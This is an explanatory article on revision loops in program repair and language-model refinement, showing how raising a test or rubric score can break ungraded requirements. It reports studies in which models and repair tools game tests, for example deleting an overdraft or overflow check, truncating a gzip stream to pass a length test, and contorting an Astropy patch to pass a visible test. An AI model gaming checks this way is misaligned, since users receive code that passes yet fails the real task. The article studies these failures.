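# Revisions that raise the grade while breaking the original task

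## What a revision loop does and what it leaves ungraded

A revision loop grades a draft, uses the grade to produce a new version, and repeats. Software engineers use such loops to repair faulty programs automatically, and developers use them with language models to improve code, essays and dialogue. Later versions usually earn better grades, but a grade rarely covers everything the task requires, so a new version can score higher while breaking something the earlier version got right.

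Every loop starts with a first draft and a task that is partly stated and partly assumed. A grader then scores the draft. The grader may be a test suite, a scanner that searches code for known weaknesses, a rubric, a person, or a language model used for scoring, called a judge model. Its feedback ranges from a bare "wrong" to a page of criticism, and the repair tool or model uses it to write a new version. A stopping rule ends the loop, commonly when the draft gets full marks or the rounds run out.

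### Repair against tests

Automated program repair is the older form of the loop. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version, in which a tool receives a buggy program and a test suite. The tests that already pass represent the behaviour to keep, and at least one failing test represents the bug. The tool outputs a patch, a change to the code that makes every test pass. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three phases: the tool locates suspicious code, generates candidate patches, and runs the tests to discard those that fail.

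*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examines GenProg, an early tool that searches for patches by a process modelled on evolution. GenProg grades a candidate by the number of tests it passes. Most of the bugs in its benchmark come with a single failing test, so the grade can rise by only one step. For these bugs, any change that makes the failing test pass without breaking the others gets the top grade, even if it breaks behaviour that no test covers.

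The behaviour that tests leave unchecked can be most of the program. A test gives the right output for one particular input, and as Yu and colleagues point out, a list of such pairs seldom specifies a program completely. Repair researchers therefore distinguish plausible patches from correct ones. As Zhang and colleagues use the terms, a patch is plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct only if it also does what the developer's intended fix does. A plausible but incorrect patch overfits the tests, a long-documented failure in repair tools.

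### Critique and rewriting

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, introduced the critique-and-rewrite loop that language models now use. Earlier systems had mostly trained a separate model to do the refining. Madaan and colleagues gave all the work to one model, without further training, and changed only the prompt. Write *x* for the task, *M* for the model, *y* for a version, *fb* for feedback and ‖ for joining texts end to end. The procedure is then:

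```
y(0)   = M( draft prompt    ‖ x )
fb(t)  = M( feedback prompt ‖ x ‖ y(t) )
y(t+1) = M( refine prompt   ‖ x ‖ y(0) ‖ fb(0) ‖ ... ‖ y(t) ‖ fb(t) )
```

The refine prompt includes all earlier versions and criticisms so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. Across seven tasks, the final versions beat one-step answers from the same model by about 20 percentage points on average, on a mix of automatic measures and human preferences.

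The critique could cover all of the task text *x*, which is present at every step, but the worked examples of criticism in the feedback prompt steer it towards certain qualities. For code optimisation, the quality was speed. In one illustration, the draft adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the feedback is that this is slow, and the new version uses the formula n(n+1)/2. Both versions give the same answer for every positive N, but for N = −2 the old code returns 0 and the new code returns 1. Negative inputs may not matter here, but a critique about speed would not have covered them either way.

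Madaan and colleagues noticed a version of this problem when they had the model invent acronyms. The feedback judged each acronym on several aspects, and a round of revision could improve one aspect while worsening another. To address this, they had the model score each aspect separately and used the scores to choose among the versions. This doesn't protect any aspect that isn't scored.

*Self-Refine* has since become standard in the field, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the techniques that use more computation to improve an answer. Critique and revision is also used to make training data. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs on their own, change the code, run tests, read the output and try again.

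The stopping rule for such an agent can determine what it misses. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes an agent, Codex CLI, that had to update a project's tests after a 12-line change to the source code. The agent found the tests that now failed, repaired them, and stopped once all tests passed and covered enough of the code. Some tests were stale, meaning they still passed but were out of date, and an agent that looks only for failures cannot find them.

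### The task and the grade

We can simplify a task to a list of yes-or-no requirements, all of which must hold. Some, such as "write clearly", come in degrees, but we can make them yes-or-no by fixing a standard. The grade is a score that depends on only some of the list. We call a property that the grader measures a graded quality, and anything else on the list an ungraded requirement.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same picture to audit coding benchmarks. They assume three nested sets of behaviour: what the tests check, what the task requires, and what the reference solution does. Passing the tests guarantees that a program does what the task requires only for the behaviour the tests check. To examine required behaviour that the official tests miss, they had a model write new tests for requirements in the task description, and kept only the tests that the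 reference solution passed. Of 4,487 submissions that had passed the official tests, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of these new tests. For one of those submissions, the official tests compared only the length of some compressed data. The model that wrote the submission passed by cutting a valid gzip stream so short that it was no longer a gzip stream.

The nesting is an assumption about well-made tasks. A test may also check something the task doesn't require, and a loop can then use its rounds to pursue a grade unrelated to the task. Or the check may test a substitute for what the user would actually use. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) traces 75.3% of failed runs to agents that either skipped a relevant check of what the user would actually do or checked a helper or substitute. For instance, an agent's own test might show that an internal merging routine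 works while the live service still uses the old behaviour.

A revision from version *x* to version *x′* is a violating revision if *x′* has a higher grade than *x* but fails at least one requirement that *x* met. The broken requirement is usually ungraded. It can be a graded one if the grade is a sum, because a version that passes two new tests and fails one that used to pass still gets a higher grade.

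### A repair in two rounds

Consider an invented function that takes money out of an account. Amounts are whole euros.

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount >= balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    return balance - amount
```

Customers have complained that the function crashes when the amount arrives as text, and that nobody can empty an account. The repair tool has three visible tests, which it can run while it revises. Taking 30 from 100 must leave 70, taking "30" as text from 100 must also leave 70, and taking 50 from 50 must leave 0. The draft passes only the first.

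In round 1 the feedback is a type error, raised because the amount is text. The tool's only change is to insert `amount = int(amount)` at the top of the function, and the grade rises to two out of three.

In round 2 the feedback is the "insufficient funds" error, which the check raises when a customer withdraws the whole balance. The tool deletes the check:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
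    amount = int(amount)
    return balance - amount
```

All three tests pass, and the loop stops. The bank also needs the function to refuse negative amounts and withdrawals larger than the balance, but no test covers either requirement.

| Version | Grade | Plain amount works | Text amount works | Whole balance works | Refuses more than the balance (ungraded) | Refuses a negative amount (ungraded) |
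|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 of 3 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| After round 1 | 2 of 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| After round 2 | 3 of 3 | yes | yes | yes | **no** | no |

Round 1 is an ordinary improvement. Round 2 is a violating revision because it lets a customer with 50 euros withdraw 80, leaving the account at −30. The right repair was to change `>=` to `>`, which would also have earned three out of three, so the grade does not favor it over the violating revision.

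Real tools have made this change. Qi and colleagues describe bugs in which a badly written check fires when it should not in one test, and no test needs it to fire when it should. The generated patches remove the check. In libtiff, a library for reading image files, the check guarded against integer overflow, and removing it brought back an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

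### Failures of another kind

The last column of the table never changes. The original function accepted negative amounts and the final one still does, so no revision caused that fault. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction for patches. They divide a program's possible inputs into those it handles wrongly and those it handles correctly. A patch that corrects only some of the wrongly handled inputs is an "incomplete fixing", and a patch that breaks some of the correctly handled ones is a "regression introduction". One patch can do both. Test-based repair starts with a failing test and accepts a patch only when no tests fail, so every accepted patch raises the grade. Any accepted patch that introduces a regression is therefore a violating revision.

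Telling the two faults apart requires checking the earlier version as well as the later one. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) did this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* by giving ten coding agents chains of 20 successive requests on the same code, 280 chains in all, and running hidden tests after every request. A "silent miss" is a request whose own tests fail although the agent has submitted the work as finished. A "regression" is a test that passed before the submission and fails after it. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents after each silent miss that verification had failed, and allowed one round of repair, the share of chains that ended fully correct rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The added repair round also raised the share of chains with at least one regression, by 3 to 9 points. Their count of regressions is broader than a count of violating revisions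 would be, because it includes anything an agent broke while adding a new feature, whether or not a grade went up at that step.

If round 2 had instead produced code that would not run, the grade would have fallen to zero, and the tool could have gone back to the round 1 version. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the choice between committing to a step and rolling it back as a basic part of controlling a model's work, and they warn that a system can exploit or overfit its validators. Rollback helps only when something signals the damage, but after a revision that breaks the original task, the available signal is a better grade.

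The user may also change the task. If the bank decides between rounds to permit overdrafts, refusing them is no longer a requirement, and the final function can let the balance go negative without breaking the task. Any comparison of two versions therefore has to use the same list of requirements for both. A reviser's guess that the user probably wouldn't mind a change does not alter that list.

### Requirements that nobody tests and requirements that nobody writes down

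In the bank example, the customers' complaints never mention overdrafts. Even if the request had ended with "and keep refusing overdrafts", that requirement would still be ungraded and the table would look the same, because stating it in the request does not add a test for it.

Agents can break a constraint even when they have it in writing. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 303 repair tasks, each with a written constraint derived from reviewers' comments on real code. Separate tests measure the repair and the constraint. Of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221, about a third, broke the constraint. One of the original review comments concerns Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor had added a feature that worked but changed a public interface, and a reviewer objected that this would break other people's code. That is a violating revision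 in the strict sense, made by a person. Other constraints ask for something new, such as an error message that names the unsupported data type, when the buggy program raised no error at all. The 221 failures therefore include both requirements that the repair broke and requirements that had never been met.

Most requirements to leave something unchanged are never written down. A programmer who reports a bug does not add that the public interface must stay intact, and someone who asks for a friendlier second paragraph does not add that the other paragraphs and their figures should stay as they are. Yao and colleagues connect this with ordinary conversation, where people leave out what they expect any listener to infer, and with customers who never list the features they take for granted.

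A rewrite can easily lose rules that were left implicit. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved an old business system to new code. The agent carried over the rules written as explicit validations. It dropped rules that the old system had enforced through optional parameters, query filters or settings loaded at startup, including a rule that blocked users from deleting certain codes.

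However, an evaluator cannot require a revision to keep every behaviour of the earlier version, or no revision would be possible. The summing function's original answer for N = −2, which the revision changed, was probably accidental. Yao and colleagues separate untested behaviour into what the task states, what it implies, and what is incidental to the reference solution, and they hold a submission only to the stated and implied parts. If more than half of the models skip an implied requirement in most of their passing submissions, they blame the task description and do not count the failure against any model. They also raise an objection to this rule, which is that training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour, so models may recognise a requirement and still skip it.

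## Choosing the grade, and why raising it can break the rest of the task

A grade reduces a whole task to a score, so versions that differ in important ways can score the same. The bank function scored three out of three both with the corrected check and with no check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models exploit gaps between the grade and the task, treats this loss of information as the root of the problem. But this loss does not explain why a loop would end up with the bad version when a good one scores just as well.

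Raising the grade can break the rest of the task in four ways. The loop may select a wrong candidate because its check lets some through. Work on the graded qualities may use up length, time or effort that the ungraded ones needed. Rewriting may damage things by accident, whatever the grade. A reviser with information about the check may write to satisfy it.

### Selection

Suppose a tool proposes many candidates and the loop keeps one that passes a check. A share *p* of the candidates is correct, and correct ones always pass. A share *f* of the wrong ones also passes, and each of these is a false acceptance. Of all candidates, then, a share *p* is correct and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and passes. The chance that a passing candidate is correct is:

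```
p / (p + (1 - p) f)
```

If a check stops nine wrong candidates in ten, then *f* = 0.1. When *p* = 0.3, a candidate that passes is correct with probability 0.3/0.37, or 81%. Harder tasks produce more wrong candidates for every right one. When *p* = 0.05, that probability falls to 0.05/0.145, or 34%, so most candidates that pass the same check are wrong.

More attempts do not raise this ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending with a correct result after *N* attempts, when the loop returns a random passing candidate, or nothing if none passes. Write *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* for the chance that one candidate passes. The chance of a correct result is then (*p*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). For the harder task it works out as follows:

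| Attempts | Correct result | Wrong result | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 27% | 52% | 21% |
| 50 | 34% | 66% | under 0.1% |

Extra attempts replace "nothing" with a result, and about two in three of those results are wrong however long the loop runs.

The table assumes that every task is equally hard. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied tasks that vary in difficulty. They had models write fresh programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, until one passed the original tests, and used a much larger set of tests to decide which passing programs were correct. False acceptances became more common as attempts went on, even though each attempt was independent of the last, because the easy problems drop out within a few attempts and the hard ones, with their low *p*, remain.

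Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model of this, using figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. In it, 58% of problems are easy (*p* = 0.87), the rest are hard (*p* = 0.13), and *f* is 0.25 for both. A program that passes at the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time, and one that passes only at the third is correct 42% of the time. In their HumanEval experiment, when the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four language models, even with free computation.

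The wrongly accepted programs also broke requirements that no test covered. One problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also dropped the decimal part of each number, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. When the prompt specified a naming style, a maximum line length or comments, the wrongly accepted programs violated the instruction more often than the correct ones did.

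The share *f* depends on the model as well as the check. Iyengar measured it on HumanEval for 17 older models and found that it rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, so anyone who swaps the model in a loop should measure *f* again. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a weaker model's passing programs are wrong more often. They measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which depends on *p* as well as on *f*, the share of wrong programs that pass. For illustration, 97% of passing programs are correct when *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.31, but 88% are correct when *p* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.015.

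A better check raises the ceiling, but collecting more verdicts may not make the check better. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, passed at least six of eight judge models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter and raised the share of correct results by up to 4.8 percentage points. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* also reports sustained gains when a model samples many answers and verifies each one itself.

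Many loops keep the highest-scoring version instead of any version that passes. The ceiling on accuracy is then the share of correct versions among the very top scores, which can be higher or lower than the share among all passing versions. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the answer scored highest by a combined set of judges and scoring models gave 86–93% correct answers on MATH-500, against about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA it gave about 43%, worse than a single judge's verdict. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that for both ways of choosing, accuracy on a given problem depends on how the check's rates of true and false acceptances change together as the pass mark moves.

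For a revision loop, the formula gives only an upper limit on violating revisions, because a wrong candidate may leave an old fault in place rather than break something the draft got right.

### Trade-off

An essay has a word limit and a coding agent has limited time, so work on what the grade rewards can displace the rest of the task. If a rubric rewards vivid examples, for instance, they can take the space needed for caveats. The economists Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that employees with several duties shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure.

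*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how bad the result can get when an optimizer maximizes an incomplete grade. In the paper's model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and utility *U* rises with each of them, but the optimizer's grade covers only some of them. Resources are limited, expressed as *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *s* is the state of the world and *C* also rises with each attribute. At the limit, one attribute can rise only if another falls.

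They prove that if the process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimizer could lower that attribute further, use what this frees to raise a graded one, and score higher. The lowest possible value might still be tolerable, so they also ask when the outcome must be terrible. They show that, for any incomplete grade, optimization eventually drives utility below any given level *u*, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every *u*, the states that are both possible and worth at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going too far in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute and some technical conditions guarantee that the set is closed and bounded.

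Their example is a recommender system with four attributes, which can easily be reduced to two. Suppose a text has clarity *a*, which the rubric grades, and completeness *b*, which it doesn't. Both are at least zero, the value of the text is *a* + *b*, and the word limit requires *a*² + *b*² ≤ 100.

| Clarity (graded) | Completeness (ungraded) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
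| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Raising the grade helps at first because the draft had too little clarity. The value peaks when the two qualities are equal, then falls below its starting level. The damage stops at 10 because completeness cannot go below zero, so this example shows the milder theorem, not the one about unlimited harm.

Now suppose the task requires completeness of at least 5. Raising clarity from 7.1 to 9.0 is then a violating revision, even though the text is still worth more overall than the first draft.

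It is unclear how closely real loops match the theorem. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a summary of the reviewers' opinions, was favourable but raised doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. A few rounds of rewriting also fall far short of maximising the grade.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a milder version in which the agent still gives some weight to the rest of the task. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, each with diminishing returns. If *w* is the true importance of a quality and *r* is its weight in the grade, the agent acts as though a graded quality were worth λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and an ungraded one (1 − λ)*w*, where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the grade drives the agent's behaviour. They prove that an ungraded quality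 never gets more effort than it would under the best division, and generally gets less.

For instance, suppose two equally important qualities have *w* = 1, with *r* = 1 and λ = 0.5, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. An equal split of effort would be best, but the agent spends 80% on the graded quality and 20% on the other.

Wang and Huang present the result as inevitable under assumptions that they think no alignment researcher could deny. But they also assume that effort on one quality does nothing for another, which is often false. For example, a programmer who simplifies a function to make it faster may also make it easier to read. They also compare the outcome with an ideal division of effort rather than with the previous draft. An ungraded quality can receive less than its ideal share of effort and still improve from one draft to the next, in which case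 no revision has broken anything.

### Erosion

Any rewrite can break an ungraded requirement, even if breaking it does nothing for the grade. Suppose each round breaks a given ungraded requirement with a small probability *q*, and nothing repairs it afterwards because the feedback doesn't cover it. The requirement is still met after *n* rounds with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* = 0.03, that probability is 0.74 after ten rounds. If five such requirements break independently, all five are still met after ten rounds with probability 0.97^50, or 0.22, so a 3% risk per round breaks at least one of them in about 78% of ten-round loops.

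*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to isolating this, because no grade guided the edits. The researchers gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields, with editing instructions in reversible pairs. In one pair, the model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference is damage. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average.

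Their figures allow a rough check of the assumptions. GPT 5.4's documents scored 94.3% for similarity to the original after two edits. At a constant rate of loss, they would have scored about 56% after twenty, but they scored 71.5%, so the loss slowed down, perhaps because the most fragile content went first. Laban and colleagues also describe the errors as sparse but severe, which casts doubt on the assumption of independence. If one bad edit breaks several requirements together, the chance that all five survive is closer to 0.74 than to 0.22. The rate of loss also varies by material. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with almost no loss. These edits reorganised whole documents, so a small correction probably carries a lower risk.

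Repeated rewriting can erode a text in a particular direction. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how rewriting changes the certainty with which a text states its claims. Each model rewrote a text five times, working from its own last version rather than the source, and the distortion accumulated at different speeds. The share of texts whose certainty still matched the original fell steadily with one Claude 4.5 model but stayed about the same with gpt-5.4-nano.

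Accumulated feedback can add to the damage. *Crafter* (2026), which describes a system for drawing scientific figures, gives the example of an instruction to enlarge the title followed by one to reduce white space. The model handles the conflict without reporting it, and the figure becomes less faithful to its source even though no single round looks wrong.

### Fitting the check

In the selection formula, *f* is the share of wrong candidates that pass by luck. A reviser that can read the check can make wrong candidates pass more often than they would by luck. If *p* stays at 0.3 while *f* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance that a passing candidate is correct falls from 81% to 46%.

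Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, observed models doing this. They started with model-written patches and tests for real Python projects. When a patch failed its test, they gave a model the test and the error logs and let it change either the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. They then checked the result with hidden tests. In one case, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy turned double quotation marks into single ones. The model revised its patch to call a text-replacement function three times, just to pass the visible test. Other patches accessed private parts of the program to pass a test, which created a security risk.

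Hiding the test from the model did not solve the problem. More than half of the patches that began passing the visible test during revision failed the hidden tests, whether or not the model had seen the visible test. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model can find a way around a test just from knowing that it has not yet passed.

Selection could explain part of that rate. The loop only worked on patches that had failed at first, so its tasks were probably harder than average. Harder tasks lower *p*, which produces more false acceptances even if no reviser fits its patch to the evaluator, as with the late attempts on HumanEval. The text of the Astropy patch is therefore better evidence of fitting than the rate is. In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish the pressure of searching for a high score from adaptation to the particular evaluator.

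### When raising a partial grade does no harm

Selection is harmless when *f* = 0, because every candidate that passes is then correct, however rare correct candidates are. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker in mathematics, which accepts only valid proofs. Fitting to such a checker is also harmless, since the only way to pass is to do the task, but few loops have a check like this.

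When qualities compete, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify several cases where raising the grade is safe. The simplest is to hold every omitted attribute fixed. Then, if the grade values the graded attributes correctly, any gain in the grade is a gain in true utility. They acknowledge that this is hard in practice, because the list of attributes to hold fixed is long and mostly unknown.

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. They also prove that if the grade covers the most sensitive attributes, small enough steps that raise the grade also raise utility, provided the optimizer takes from omitted attributes only what it can use on graded ones. In the clarity example, clarity starts as the more sensitive quality and stays so until the two are equal. The person in charge should then change the grade. Regular updates of this kind preserve the guarantee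 until all the sensitivities that matter are equal.

This local result protects total value, but not each requirement. Completeness fell in every row of the table, even where the text was improving. If every requirement of the task must hold, it is safest to keep the ones the grade omits fixed, or at least above the required level.

Optimization is also harmless when there is slack. In round 1 of the bank example, converting text to a number removed nothing that another requirement needed. A draft well under its word limit has room to become clearer without losing anything. When the graded and ungraded qualities support each other, improving one improves the other, as when a simpler function is both faster and easier to read.

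### Telling the mechanisms apart

A single bad revision seldom reveals its cause. The repair tool that deleted the overdraft check may have tried several edits and kept the first that passed, or it may have worked backwards from the test. Rates over many tasks are more informative, and so are deliberate changes to the loop:

| Mechanism | Change to the loop | Result to expect if the mechanism is at work |
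|---|---|---|
| Selection | Replace revision with fresh, independent drafts and keep one that passes | On equally hard tasks, passing drafts are wrong about as often as passing revisions were |
| Trade-off | Relax the limit on length, time or effort | Ungraded qualities recover while the grade stays high |
| Erosion | Ask for the same number of rewrites, with no grade or feedback | Requirements go on breaking at about the same rate |
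| Fitting | After the loop ends, swap the visible test for another test of the same behaviour | Revisions that passed the old test fail the new one more often than fresh drafts that passed it |

The timing of the damage also helps distinguish a trade-off from erosion. Under a trade-off, an ungraded quality should fall in the rounds where the grade rises, and fall most where the grade rises most. Erosion should break requirements in any round, including those that leave the grade unchanged. To see either pattern, someone has to check the ungraded requirements after every round, not just at the end.

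The mechanisms can also act together, so a positive result for one does not rule out the others. Erosion lowers *p* by adding accidental breaks to candidates that would otherwise be correct, and selection then lets through the breaks that the check cannot detect.

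## Repairing code until the visible tests pass

Program repair has the longest record of revisions that raise the grade and do damage, because researchers can split a program's tests into two sets. The repair tool uses the visible tests, and the researchers run the held-out tests after it finishes. A patch that passes the visible tests and fails the held-out tests overfits, but it may not have caused those failures, since the program may have failed the same tests before the repair. The most useful studies therefore test the unrepaired program too.

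### Student programs with two test suites

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, applied this method to 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, all homework from a beginners' course. The assignments included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables. The instructor wrote one test suite for each assignment from its text, and the researchers generated a second with KLEE, a program that looks for inputs to exercise every branch of a reference solution.

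Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, tried to fix the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. GenProg evolves its patches, while TrpAutoRepair tries single random edits. GenProg found at least one passing patch for 60% of these programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57%. For both tools, the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests.

When a program already passed most of its visible tests, TrpAutoRepair's patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. GenProg did slightly better on such programs, but with hardly any net gain. These trends were weak, but they make sense because a nearly correct program has few faults to fix and a lot of working behavior that a patch could break.

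In one example, a student's median function gave the right answer for five of the six orderings of three different numbers and no answer for the sixth. This time GenProg used the generated tests, and the instructor's tests were held out. GenProg removed one condition and added a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first.

| Input | Right answer | Student's draft | After GenProg's patch |
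|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 8, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | **8** |
| 6, 8, 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | **2** |

The function went from passing five of the six visible tests to passing all six, but the number of orderings it handled correctly fell from five to four. Only one visible test had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median. With a different random seed, GenProg instead added a final line that returns the third number when no earlier rule applies. That patch earned the same grade and handles all six orderings.

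Patches built on the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built on the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. Part of this gap may arise because swapping the suites also changes which tests are used for the final evaluation. The finding still matters for current loops, where a language model often writes the tests. Larger visible suites also produced better patches. Trimming unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches had no measurable effect, and running several of its patches together and taking the most common output did not help significantly.

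The students had also revised their programs towards a test score. They could submit as often as they liked, and after each submission the course system showed them how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not the tests themselves. Their final programs overfitted too, even though they had the assignment in front of them. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between students and tools in the share of held-out tests passed, although the students' results varied more.

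### Deleted code and damage in real projects

GenProg's developers reported repairing 55 of 105 defects in larger, real C programs, but when Qi and colleagues examined the patches, they found correct ones for only two defects. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the visible tests. This was partly because some of the scripts that accepted patches checked only that the program ended without an error code.

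Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the visible tests, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning from a function early. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to test how much GenProg's elaborate search contributed. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for 2.

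Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on those defects, but it produced no patches. They suggest that GenProg may have had no correct patch to find. A later tool could build correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's edits could have produced only 3 of those. When there is no correct patch to find, *p* in the selection formula is zero, and a better check can only replace a wrong result with no result.

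Motwani, Soto and colleagues (2020), in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, used the two-suite method on 357 defects from real Java projects. They ran four repair tools and assessed patches for defects where they could generate good held-out tests. The share of patches that passed every held-out test ranged from 13.8% for Par, which applies templates based on developers' past fixes, to 46.1% for SimFix, which adapts similar code from the same project.

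They also tested the unrepaired programs, which passed 98.3% of the held-out tests on average. After patching, the average was about 96%. They compared only the best patch each tool found for each defect, a choice meant to favor the tools. Of these 137 patches, 39 (28.5%) broke more held-out tests than they fixed, and all 39 were violating revisions. The share of patches that broke something could be higher, because a patch that fixes two tests and breaks one counts as an improvement. Patches were better when the visible test suite was larger, as with the student programs, but the effect was extremely small.

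### Refining a patch with a language model

GenProg and its contemporaries had no access to the bug report and could not reason about what a program was for. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether language models had solved the problem. They used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues reported against Python projects. For each task, one model-based system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue. A good test fails on the old code and passes on correctly repaired code. The researchers judged the results with the benchmark's official tests, which stayed hidden.

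With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the generated test. Of these, 50 (21.8%) failed the official tests. The other 220 pairs of patch and test went into a refinement loop:

1. The loop runs the test on the old code and the patched code, and stops if the test fails on the first and passes on the second.
2. Otherwise, a model acting as critic reads the error logs, the changed functions and the test, and chooses whether to revise the code or the test.
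3. The model writes the revision. Its prompt includes the test and extra information, such as the line that probably contains the bug and the relevant line of the issue.
4. If the new pair still does not succeed, the loop compares its reward with that of the old pair and keeps the better one. It runs for at most 15 rounds.

The reward is the average of three parts:

```
reward = 1/3 (test fails on the old code: 1 or 0)
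       + 1/3 (test passes on the new code: 1 or 0)
       + 1/3 (share of changed lines that the test runs)
```

Suppose a test fails on both versions and runs half of the changed lines. The reward is 1/3 + 0 + 1/6, or 0.5. If a revision still fails but the test runs all of its changed lines, it scores 0.67 and replaces the earlier patch. A revision could raise the score this way by handling a second case of the bug, or by deleting a line for a case that the test never reaches. All three parts of the reward compare the code with the test, and none checks the code or the test against the issue.

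After refinement, 22 more pairs passed. In Ahmed and colleagues' main count, 14 of these 22 patches failed the official tests, but their breakdown by experimental condition gives 15. Either way, about two thirds were wrong. Adding the 14 to the earlier 50 raises the overfitting rate from 21.8% to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

The overall rate rose only slightly because refined patches made up a small share of the total. A developer deciding whether to merge a patch needs to know whether it passed before or after refinement. With Claude, 78% of the patches that passed on the first attempt were correct, compared with roughly a third of those that passed only after refinement.

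By the second count, 7 of the 22 refined patches passed the official tests. One of those 7 tasks had been solved before refinement, and refinement broke correct patches for two other tasks, so the net gain was 4 tasks, or about 1% of the benchmark. The two broken patches are clear violating revisions. The other 13 failing patches were already wrong before refinement, although refinement may have broken further behaviour in some of them. Its main effect on these 13 was to put a passing test beside a patch that did not solve the issue.

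In most of the successful refinements, the model changed the code but not the test. The Astropy patch with its three text replacements came from this loop.

If a model writes code to suit the test, hiding the test might help. Ahmed and colleagues tried this by first removing the test from the prompt, then removing the extra information too.

| Model | What the prompt included | Passed after refinement | Failed the official tests |
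|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and extra information | 22 | 15 (68%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Extra information only | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Neither | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| GPT-4o | Test and extra information | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| GPT-4o | Extra information only | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| GPT-4o | Neither | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Hiding the test reduced the number of patches that passed, including the number of correct ones, but did not clearly reduce the share that were wrong. Each row has so few patches that the differences between the percentages could easily be due to chance.

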